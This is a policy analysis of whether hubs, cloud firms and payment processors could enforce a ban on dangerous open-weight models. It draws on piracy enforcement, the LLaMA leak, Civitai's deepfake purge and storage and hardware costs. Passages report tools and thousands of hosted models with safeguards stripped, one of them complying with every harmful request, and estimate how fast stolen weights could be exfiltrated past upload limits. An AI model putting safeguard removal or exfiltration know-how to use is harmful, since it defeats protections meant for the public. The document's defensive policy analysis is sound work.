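American internet providers now have less reason to act against customers who pirate. Sony Music and other record companies sued Cox Communications because it kept serving customers after receiving more than 160,000 notices of infringement. In 2019 a jury awarded the companies $1 billion for infringement of more than 10,000 works, as Stohr recounts in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

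The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 25 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider is liable for contributing to customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe isn't enough. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning decades of lower-court decisions that based liability on knowledge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other grounds for holding providers liable, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's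 *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

The ruling may also weaken notice and takedown, because a company that is harder to sue needs the DMCA's protection less. But Cox only carried traffic, and a company that stores infringing files may still face other kinds of claims.

*Cox* interprets copyright law, so it wouldn't stop Congress from giving hubs and internet providers duties under a ban on model weights. But if a statute prohibited only the sharing of a model and left courts to decide who else was responsible, courts might well follow the same reasoning and excuse hubs and internet providers, which have many lawful uses and don't intend to spread prohibited models. So the statute would have to specify what they must do once they know about a prohibited model.

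### The LLaMA leak

Copyright owners have already sent takedown notices for model weights. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

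In a notice to GitHub, Meta (2023) complained about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the LLaMA weights. Meta's agent had reviewed what the notice called a "representative number" of the hundreds of copies other users had made, and believed that all or most infringed. Based on that statement, GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 projects. On Hugging Face, osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta wanted another LLaMA page removed, and asked both sides to discuss the request in public.

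The owner of llama-dl sent a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored the project, and Meta apparently took no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. The BitTorrent copies didn't depend on GitHub or Hugging Face anyway. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). The next month Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most businesses to use. Few people then had reason to look for the leaked model, so the lawful substitute probably reduced demand for it more than the notices did.

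When Miqu-70B leaked in early 2024, Mistral did not ask for its removal. The company's chief executive instead suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the uploader might credit Mistral. Meta has continued to send legal notices. The software project Heretic removed its altered versions of Llama after receiving one in 2026, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*.

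These cases may make leaks look harder to contain than they are, because the public might never hear of one that a developer stopped quickly. But Meta had lawyers, a clear claim that the release was unauthorised and the cooperation of two large hosts, and it still couldn't recall LLaMA.

### Does copyright protect weights?

No American court appears to have decided whether copyright covers model weights, and Meta's dispute over llama-dl ended before a judge could consider the question. US copyright requires a human author. A developer chooses a model's design and training data, but a program calculates the weights, so it is doubtful that copyright covers them.

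Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, accused the company behind the B612 camera app of copying its model for turning photographs and videos into comic-style pictures. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin under unfair competition law but not under copyright law, as the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reported. The judges held that a model's structure and parameters, meaning its weights, are "competitive interests" that the law protects, according to China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). The ruling helps a company against a rival that takes its model, but it probably wouldn't help much against a hobbyist who reposts the weights for free.

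Courts have also considered whether a model's weights can infringe copyright in the works it was trained on. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, a Munich court decided that a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it, while the High Court in London held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, music and book publishers could demand that hubs remove some open-weight models, whether or not the models are dangerous.

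A ban wouldn't depend on copyright, because the statute itself would make sharing the model illegal. But film studios and record companies pay people to search for copies because they expect to earn more if the copies disappear, and Meta hired the firm that sent its notice to GitHub. No such owner would be looking for copies of Heron, so the government would have to pay for the search.

### Many copies or one

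The harm from piracy grows with the number of people who do it. If a blocking order stops a tenth of the pirates who would pay if they couldn't pirate, copyright owners recover about a tenth of their losses, no matter who the remaining pirates are. By contrast, a dangerous model may need to reach only one capable attacker to do its harm.

Even so, a ban that some people evade can be very valuable, because reducing the number of copies can reduce the danger. Suppose that 1,000 people would try to make a pathogen with Heron, and that each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The probability of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A ban that kept the model from 900 of them at random would cut it to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%.

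But the piracy record suggests that a ban would stop casual attackers more often than determined ones. The British blocks changed the habits of many users, yet the 122 heaviest users in the 2014 data still averaged 62 visits a month to unblocked piracy sites afterwards, down from 179. Suppose instead that 900 of Heron's would-be attackers are casual, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, while the other 100 are skilled and determined, each with a 1 in 100 chance. Without a ban, the probability of a disaster is about 67%. If the ban stops every casual attacker and none of the determined ones, the probability falls only to 63%, even though nine-tenths of the attackers no longer have the model.

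Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth. A would-be attacker may be dangerous but easily discouraged, and someone who is good at finding pirated films isn't necessarily good at biology. The film studies can't settle this, because they measured what ordinary viewers did when they could lawfully watch through a cheap subscription. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen would have no lawful alternative.

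The piracy record is therefore most encouraging for a ban meant to keep a model out of commercial products and ordinary use, where most people could switch to a lawful model. It is also fairly encouraging for models that offenders have adapted to produce abuse images or fake intimate pictures. Each user of such a model can create new victims, so stopping even some people from finding one prevents some harm, although no lawful substitute will draw committed offenders away.

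Delay may also be a realistic aim if the government acts before anyone publishes the weights. Holding Heron back for a year could give vaccine makers and DNA suppliers time to prepare. The LLaMA case suggests that once the weights are public, the chance to delay their spread lasts only days. Nothing in 25 years of piracy enforcement suggests that takedowns and blocking would keep a published model from a well-organised terrorist group or a foreign government.

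## Which companies could cut off distribution?

Model hubs and companies that run models for customers could cut off most casual access to a prohibited model. Cloud companies, payment processors, search engines and delivery networks could make the model harder to find or more expensive to distribute, but they know less about it and have less direct control over it.

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that helps novices make pathogens, releases it. The weights go on a model hub, and the software for running them goes on a *code host* such as GitHub, where programmers publish projects. A *content delivery network* keeps temporary copies in many cities to speed up downloads. Some users rent computers from a cloud company to run Heron. Others pay an *inference service*, which runs the model on its own machines and sends back answers. A payment processor handles the bills, and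 search engines bring new users to the hub.

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can put pressure on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Files, descriptions, uploaders and downloads | Hosting and downloads | Courts and regulators where it does business |
| Code host | Software, small weight files and links | Hosting of the project | Courts, regulators and copyright owners |
| Inference service | The model, every prompt and every answer | Use of the model on its machines | Governments where it has offices, servers or customers |
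| Cloud company | The customer, the machines and, if it looks, stored files | Storage and computing | Courts, regulators and export-control officials |
| Content delivery network | Files and web addresses that pass through it | Fast delivery | Courts where it operates |
| Payment processor | Who pays whom, and how much | Income | Financial regulators and card networks |
| Search engine | Public pages and people's searches | Discovery through search | Courts, regulators and copyright owners |

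An inference service is the easiest of these to regulate. It usually chooses which models to offer, so an order naming Heron would be enough, without a fingerprint. It can also block particular uses. In 2023 OctoML, which generated images for Civitai, added its own filter after an investigation by 404 Media. When a reporter then asked Civitai's generator for a nude woman, it returned a notice that OctoML had blocked the image. The filter did not affect models that people had downloaded from Civitai and ran at home.

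A content delivery network has much less power, because a site that loses one can hire another. Cloudflare dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022, and the forum came back through other providers. Search engines can hide a page from new users but not from people who already have the address.

Hugging Face matters more than any other hub. It has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 September, Nvidia agreed to buy it for about $13 billion. Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever* reports that the companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

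Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole industry, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*. Nvidia signed the July letter defending open weights and sells the chips that run them, so it has a commercial reason to keep many models available on the hub. But it depends on the US government for export licences, which would give officials some leverage over what the hub hosts. In another deal between two businesses in the table, the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many open-weight models through one service.

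### How hubs began to moderate models

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open-weight language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for hateful posts. Kilcher used the model to post over 30,000 messages on the same board, then published it on Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. After three days its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment on the model's public discussion page, but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the one-click demo. Staff later decided to block access completely.

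One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale think models are hard to moderate because they are both tools and content. A model may have memorised illegal or copyrighted material, and people can use it for purposes its maker never considered. In 2023, neither the main online platform laws nor the main AI laws clearly covered model hubs, so the companies running them were making their own rules.

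Hubs experimented with licences that forbid harmful uses, and with *gating*, which makes users accept conditions or ask permission before downloading. These measures may discourage careless users and give the hub a record of who downloaded the file, but they can't control what someone does with the weights afterwards.

GitHub faced a similar problem with hacking tools in March 2021, when it removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Criminals were using the same flaws at the time. Security researchers objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then changed its policy to generally allow such research, but kept the power to restrict a project during an active attack. A model hub could likewise suspend a model during an emergency without declaring it permanently illegal.

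### Image tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face now has a content policy that prohibits sexual content that involves minors or was made without the explicit consent of the people shown. Its enforcement has been weak. In June 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics studied Spaces, pages on Hugging Face where visitors can run a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reported that seven of the nine leading image-editing models undressed a woman when given a plain six-word prompt. The researchers used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming a real person.

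The researchers also used a language model to review the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of the Spaces contained any check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the picture a user submitted. To find out what people asked for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces that only returned an error message. In a week they logged 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor.

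Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use. But the figure could be too high, since people who received an error may have reworded their request and tried again. Even so, a few obscure pages received roughly 650 attempts to undress or sexualise someone and about 50 sexual requests concerning minors.

Senator Maggie Hassan demanded an explanation in a letter on the Joint Economic Committee's website (2026). According to the letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use, but reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could easily do it.

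Bouchaud has the stronger case about Spaces that run on Hugging Face's own servers. In an August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the researchers announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1* also describes a small filter that developers can add to score image-editing prompts for their risk of abuse. But the company is right about downloaded models, which run on computers it can't monitor.

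Hugging Face has been more thorough about malicious code. According to OODA Loop, it scans uploads for hidden programs that could attack anyone who opens the file, and shows users the results. It also deleted a model falsely presented as 23andMe's that contained password-stealing code. A scanner can find such code by inspecting the file, but it can't find a model's harmful abilities that way.

### Models without safeguards

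Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November, in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. That is about 1 in 450 of the models on the site. The count leaves out untagged models, but it includes many that may not be dangerous, because weak models have little harmful knowledge for safeguards to block.

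Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed an altered version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. It left up another altered GLM-5.3 from the same developer, as well as other models with similar advertising. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one. In 2022, by contrast, the public could follow the argument over GPT-4chan.

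Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed was different. Anthropic's tests support some of that concern. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

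But deleting every model that answers such questions would also remove tools like GLM 5.2, the previous version, which Hugging Face's own investigators needed in July.

### Civitai and the payment processors

Outside pressure forced Civitai, a large hub for image models, to remove a whole category of models, those that imitate real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the site hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times. Four-fifths were also tagged as a common kind of adapter. Some of the models imitated people who weren't famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

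Hawkins and colleagues also examined 15,349 versions of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged about 2,080 to be *deepfake models*, intended to produce pictures of an identifiable person. Of these, 96% targeted women.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion versions examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
| Deepfake models among them | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
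| Flux versions examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Deepfake models among them | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

Civitai's rules may explain part of the difference. They banned sexual pictures of real people but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so a model could stay up if its sample pictures weren't sexual. Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised to generate child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. This suggests that a hub can enforce a rule well when it looks for violations itself.

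In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, under pressure from payment processors that didn't want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. No court or regulator had ordered the ban. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, whose data appear in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

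Users had warning of the ban and organised an archive. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, often under names that didn't reveal whom the models imitated. The earlier study counted fewer than 200 deepfake models on Hugging Face, but it left out rarely downloaded models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The files should have been easy to recognise. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their SHA-256 hashes, and the archive's index used the same hashes, so many of the new uploads were probably exact copies. If Civitai had shared its list and Hugging Face had checked uploads against it, hash matching would have caught these copies. But Hugging Face would first have had to decide to remove them, and its policy was unclear. Hawkins and colleagues thought the policy prohibited content that represented people without their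 consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people.

Hugging Face acted mostly in response to complaints. When journalists sent it a list of links in July 2025, it removed some of the models but left others, including one that referred to an actress at the age of 15, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Nearly a year later, most of those accounts still existed, and the site hosted more than a dozen tools for making fake nude pictures of political figures, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

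Banning accounts might have achieved a good deal. On Civitai 2,804 people had uploaded celebrity models, but one of them was responsible for 975.

The payment processors probably did reduce casual use of the deleted models. About 45,000 of those models hadn't turned up on Hugging Face by July 2025, though some may have appeared later or elsewhere, and someone who browsed the site for a celebrity's name wouldn't have found most of the archived ones. Nobody seems to have measured downloads or abusive pictures before and after the ban, so the size of the effect is unknown.

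Deepfake adapters are also unusually easy to replace. Many makers need only about 20 photographs and an ordinary gaming computer, so a person who can't find a deleted adapter can make another. Nobody could replace Heron with so little data and hardware, so in that respect removing it from hubs would achieve more than Civitai's ban did.

Payment processors have less influence where little money changes hands. Makers of celebrity models on Civitai had received only about $1,500 in tips in total, so most of them weren't working for the money. The processors could pressure Civitai because the hub itself needed income, and they could do the same to Hugging Face, but not to a volunteer who gives files away. Sellers may also switch to other forms of payment. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, a study of 20 websites that digitally undress people, found that the sites' payment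 methods included cryptocurrencies as well as credit cards.

### What the law can already require of hubs

American law gives the authorities few ways to make a hub remove a model. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over what users upload, with exceptions that include federal criminal law and intellectual property. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, requires websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's notice, as ASIS International explained before the bill was signed. The act does not cover the models that generate such images.

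European authorities have more options. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to act on notices of illegal content. An amendment to the EU's AI Act, due to apply from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make nonconsensual intimate images or CSAM, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. But *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ban targets apps, while the underlying tools are on Hugging Face. It may be unclear whether Hugging Face or the person who created a Space is responsible.

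After the AI Forensics report, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Once in force, Britain's section 72 would give a hub a reason to remove abuse-image generators promptly after learning of them.

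### Should hosts be liable for Chinese models?

During the dispute over Kimi K3, American officials were reportedly considering liability for companies that host Chinese models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Host liability would answer this common objection because it would leave downloaded copies alone and affect only companies with lawyers and assets at risk.

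MacCarthy makes the same argument for models that fail a safety test, and much of it is right. Popular AI software fetches weights from Hugging Face automatically, so removing a model would interrupt many users at once. Most businesses would switch to a lawful model. The government would also avoid the constitutional problems of punishing possession at home.

A rule based on Chinese origin would be much harder for hubs to obey than a rule naming Heron. Developers around the world have fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models, merged them with others and published the results under new names. If the rule covered derivatives, Hugging Face would need to know which of 3 million models derive from Chinese ones. A rule covering only files that Chinese companies uploaded would let American users repost exact copies.

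The threat of liability would also encourage hubs to remove too much. Hugging Face earns about $150 million a year and hosts about 3 million models, or roughly $50 per model. Suppose it had to pay $100,000 for each prohibited model it failed to remove. Deleting a typical model would then make financial sense whenever the chance that it was prohibited exceeded 1 in 2,000 ($50 / $100,000), even if that meant deleting almost 2,000 lawful models for each prohibited one.

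This exaggerates the incentive to delete popular models, since customers would leave if those disappeared. But most models have few users who would complain. If a fingerprint test flagged 380 models and about half were lawful, a hub facing this penalty would probably delete all 380.

A narrower rule would make hosts liable only if they ignored an official notice that identified a particular model. Hubs would then remove the listed files and use their chunk-hashing systems to search for copies, but would have no reason to delete every model derived from a Chinese one. The government would have to identify derivatives itself, which would be more work, but it would know better than a company afraid of liability which models the ban was meant to cover.

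### Foreign hubs and peer-to-peer sharing

If American hubs removed a Chinese model, users could still download it from ModelScope, Alibaba's hub in China. ModelScope had more than 10,000 models and a growing international user base in April, according to *The problem* (2026), an article from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source computing infrastructure. Its collection is small compared with Hugging Face's, but it includes major Chinese models such as Qwen, the models an American ban would target.

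MacCarthy wants the United States to gain leverage for an agreement with China by requiring any AI model sold to Americans to meet US safety rules. Washington might also have some influence over Alibaba, which has American investors and customers. But Alibaba would be reluctant to delete a competitor's model, or its own, on American orders without Beijing's approval. The two countries seem more likely to agree on a model that threatens both of them, such as Heron, than on Kimi K3, whose success China has reason to welcome.

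Users are also building networks that need no central site. AI-Radar describes Noema Atlas, which sends weights directly between users' computers. Its developers were responding to fears that a government would restrict Chinese models on central sites. Like Civitai's announcement, the threat of a ban can encourage people to prepare for one.

Governments couldn't easily prohibit peer-to-peer file sharing, because companies use it for ordinary work. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation gives the example of a company that needs to put a 130-gigabyte model on 200 machines. If each machine downloaded its own copy, the hub would have to send 26 terabytes, but the machines can pass pieces to one another instead.

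Peer-to-peer networks are a poorer substitute for a hub when users don't already know what they want. A hub offers descriptions, reviews, working demos and a check for malicious code. A network without a central operator may offer some of these, but users have nobody to hold responsible if a file turns out to be dangerous. Businesses would have a strong reason to avoid these networks, but a group that wanted to use Heron for work on a pathogen might accept the risk.

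### Removal without due process

A company can remove a model faster than a court can, but the people affected may have no way to challenge the removal. Civitai's ban covered models of all real people, not only women in sexual pictures. Two of the models that users moved to Hugging Face imitated Vladimir Putin, and their makers could have wanted them for political satire. A court might have distinguished satire from pornography, but the payment processors didn't have to, and a developer who disagreed had no contract with them and nowhere to appeal.

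The danger of informal government pressure grows as fewer companies control distribution. If Nvidia owns the largest hub and officials can influence it through export licences, those officials might get a model removed with a phone call. The developer would have no order to challenge in court, and the public might never learn why the model disappeared. The Supreme Court objected to similar informal pressure on booksellers in *Bantam Books*.

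Legislators could reduce these risks by requiring written notices that give the file's hash, the legal basis for removal and the evidence that the file is a copy or derivative of a prohibited model. The hub would tell the uploader, keep the file in a sealed archive and restore it if an independent reviewer found a mistake. The file should stay offline during an appeal, because a model like Heron could spread widely if a hub restored it after a counter-notice, as GitHub does in copyright cases. Since an appeal would keep even a lawful model offline, the reviewer should have to decide within days, and the authority should pay compensation when it gets a lawful model removed.

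## Does file size limit the spread of a model?

File size does little to stop people copying even the largest open-weight models. If every hub removed a prohibited model, a company that already had the weights could still send them to another company in a few hours, and a hobbyist could download them in a day or two. Size matters more to people who want to run the model, because running it takes much more expensive hardware than storing it. A large file size also helps a developer guard unpublished weights.

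### How big the files are

The size of a model's files depends on how many weights it has and how many bits each one takes:

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per weight, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot stores most of them in 4 bits, so the formula gives 1.4 TB. The download is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026). Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format, which adds a shared scaling number for each small group of weights. Some parts of K3 also stay at higher precision, according to SGLang, a project that makes software for running models. In November Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made this model by training K3 further, so it is in the same size class.

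The table compares K3 with smaller models and a film. A copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* on Hugging Face takes up 595 GB. DeepSeek distilled the smallest model from R1 in 2025, and the size listed for it comes from the formula. The film lasts two hours and streams at 5 megabits a second, an ordinary rate for high definition. Heron is the imaginary prohibited model with 100 billion weights.

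| File | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight model, 4-bit | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Two-hour film | 4.5 GB | 36 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Heron, 4-bit | 50 GB | 7 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| Heron, 16-bit | 200 GB | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 595 GB | 1.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |

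These times assume that the connection runs at full speed throughout. At the same speeds, a full terabyte takes 2.2 hours or 22 hours.

A company with a gigabit connection could download K3 in an afternoon, while a hobbyist might need a day and a half. The disk space to store it would cost less than $80, even at $50 a terabyte, which is well above the 2025 price of large hard drives. Passing the model on takes longer, because many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. Uploading K3 at 20 megabits a second takes about a week, although a peer-to-peer network can split that work among many people.

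Storage costs more for volunteers who publish altered versions of a model than for people who keep a private copy. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a shrunken copy of Kimi K3, asks for donations and describes Hugging Face storage as the main bottleneck. Size may therefore reduce the number of full-sized derivatives on hubs, but it won't stop anyone from keeping a private copy.

K3 is too large to fit on most phones, but a 4-bit copy of Heron would fit on many of them, and DeepSeek's small model takes up less space than the film.

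### Storing a model and running it

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in memory as well as on disk. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running that model at home, gives a rule of thumb that total memory should roughly equal the file size. The chips also need room for a record of the conversation so far, which SGLang's figures imply would take about 27 GB on each chip for a million-token conversation with K3.

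Dividing K3's 1,560 GB by the memory of one chip gives the smallest number that could hold the weights. Working setups use more.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Fewest that could hold K3 | Number in working setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 to 32 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on the 32 H100s, which it rents out for $64 an hour. The lower H200 figure comes from vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of instructions for a popular program that runs models, and the higher one from NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026).

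At $64 an hour, a day's use costs about $1,500, so a small criminal group could afford to run K3 for a short project. But the group would have to rent from a cloud company, which supports MacCarthy's view that most people need such companies to run a powerful model. The argument is weaker for Heron, because three H100s could hold its original weights and one could hold the 4-bit copy.

### Slower hardware

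People can also run large models without data-centre chips if they are willing to wait. For comparison, K3 produces 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 Nvidia data-centre chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), or 370 if a small model drafts several tokens at a time for K3 to check. At 118 tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer (about 1,500 words) takes 17 seconds.

MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, describes a test of K3 on linked Mac Studios, desktop computers that cost about $16,000 each. They produced 14.7 tokens a second, so the same answer would take over two minutes. The Macs took about four hours to build a web application, while a cloud service took 15 minutes. The cloud service used different models, so the hardware may not explain the whole gap.

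An earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, needed less. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* cites a test in which the engineer Jeff Geerling ran it on four Mac Studios at about 28 tokens a second. The four machines together drew less than 500 watts, roughly as much as a gaming computer.

A computer without enough memory to hold a model can read the weights from its disk as it needs them. This works best with mixture-of-experts models, because each token needs only some of the weights. In March Willison reported that one person had run Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. Another ran a model with 397 billion weights on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second, so 2,000 tokens would take nearly an hour.

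K3 would be even slower on such a device. It uses 104 billion weights for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, or at least 52 GB of data. A laptop disk that reads 5 GB a second would take about 10 seconds to read the data for each token, so a 2,000-token answer would take almost six hours. Keeping the most frequently used weights in memory would shorten this, but K3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which can add thousands of tokens. This would be too slow for a business, but someone who wanted only a few answers could leave the computer running overnight.

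Shrinking the files further makes a model easier to spread, with some loss of quality. Unsloth offers an 861 GB version of K3 with a "top-1 accuracy" of about 90%, and a 594 GB version with about 79%. The smaller version can run on a Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 GB of memory. Top-1 accuracy usually means how often the shrunken model's first choice for the next token matches the original's. Many mismatches are harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms, so the percentages don't measure how much dangerous ability survives.

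### Small models that match older large ones

As 爱范儿 points out, most people who ran DeepSeek-R1 at home in 2025 used the distilled versions, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, rather than the full model, with 671 billion, and an ordinary Mac mini could run the smaller ones. Moonshot released no distilled versions of K3, but other developers can train small models on K3's output.

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that some open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 were as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the 4 GB DeepSeek model in the table above scored 61% in May 2025 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 60% the previous October. The original GPT-4 scored 31% in 2023, and Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion weights, about 220 times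 as many as the DeepSeek model.

Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. A good score on science questions also does not show that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, the DeepSeek model scored 74% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77%.

The study is more than a year old, but newer evidence also suggests a short delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. At a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a gaming chip with 32 GB of memory would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, the one Hugging Face's investigators used. This is one person's forecast, and it concerns a future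 model, not a compressed copy of GLM 5.2.

If the trend continues, hardware costs will keep a given ability away from hobbyists for perhaps a year or two. By then, a lawful or distilled model a tenth of Heron's size might do what Heron can.

### Guarding weights before release

The large size of model weights can help a developer that hasn't published them prevent theft. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed security experts and set out five levels of protection for model weights. At the third level, meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, one option is to let researchers work with the weights only on a secure server that limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a yearly limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights.

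In RAND's example, a server sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a 1 TB model would take about 285 years. A thief might not need the whole terabyte, because a 4-bit copy works nearly as well and part of a mixture of experts might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the model. Copying a tenth of the model, or 100 GB, would still take more than 28 years.

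A limit on output has to apply to the total across all accounts. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 GB, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take that much in two months.

Uploads are harder to limit on servers that answer customers, because those servers have to send out data all day. Suppose a company's customers receive 50 billion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each. The upload limit would have to be at least 200 GB a day, and at that rate a thief could copy a 1 TB model in five days. But using the whole limit would leave every customer without an answer, which the company would notice, and using only 1% of it would take 500 days. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* similarly argues that even a loose limit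 forces an attacker to take over a substantial share of the outgoing traffic.

Anthropic introduced an early version of these limits when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its security systems can block unusually heavy outgoing traffic, and the company expected to tighten the limits over time. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and disruptive. For its fourth level, which is meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit so that an intruder can't remove it by taking over the software.

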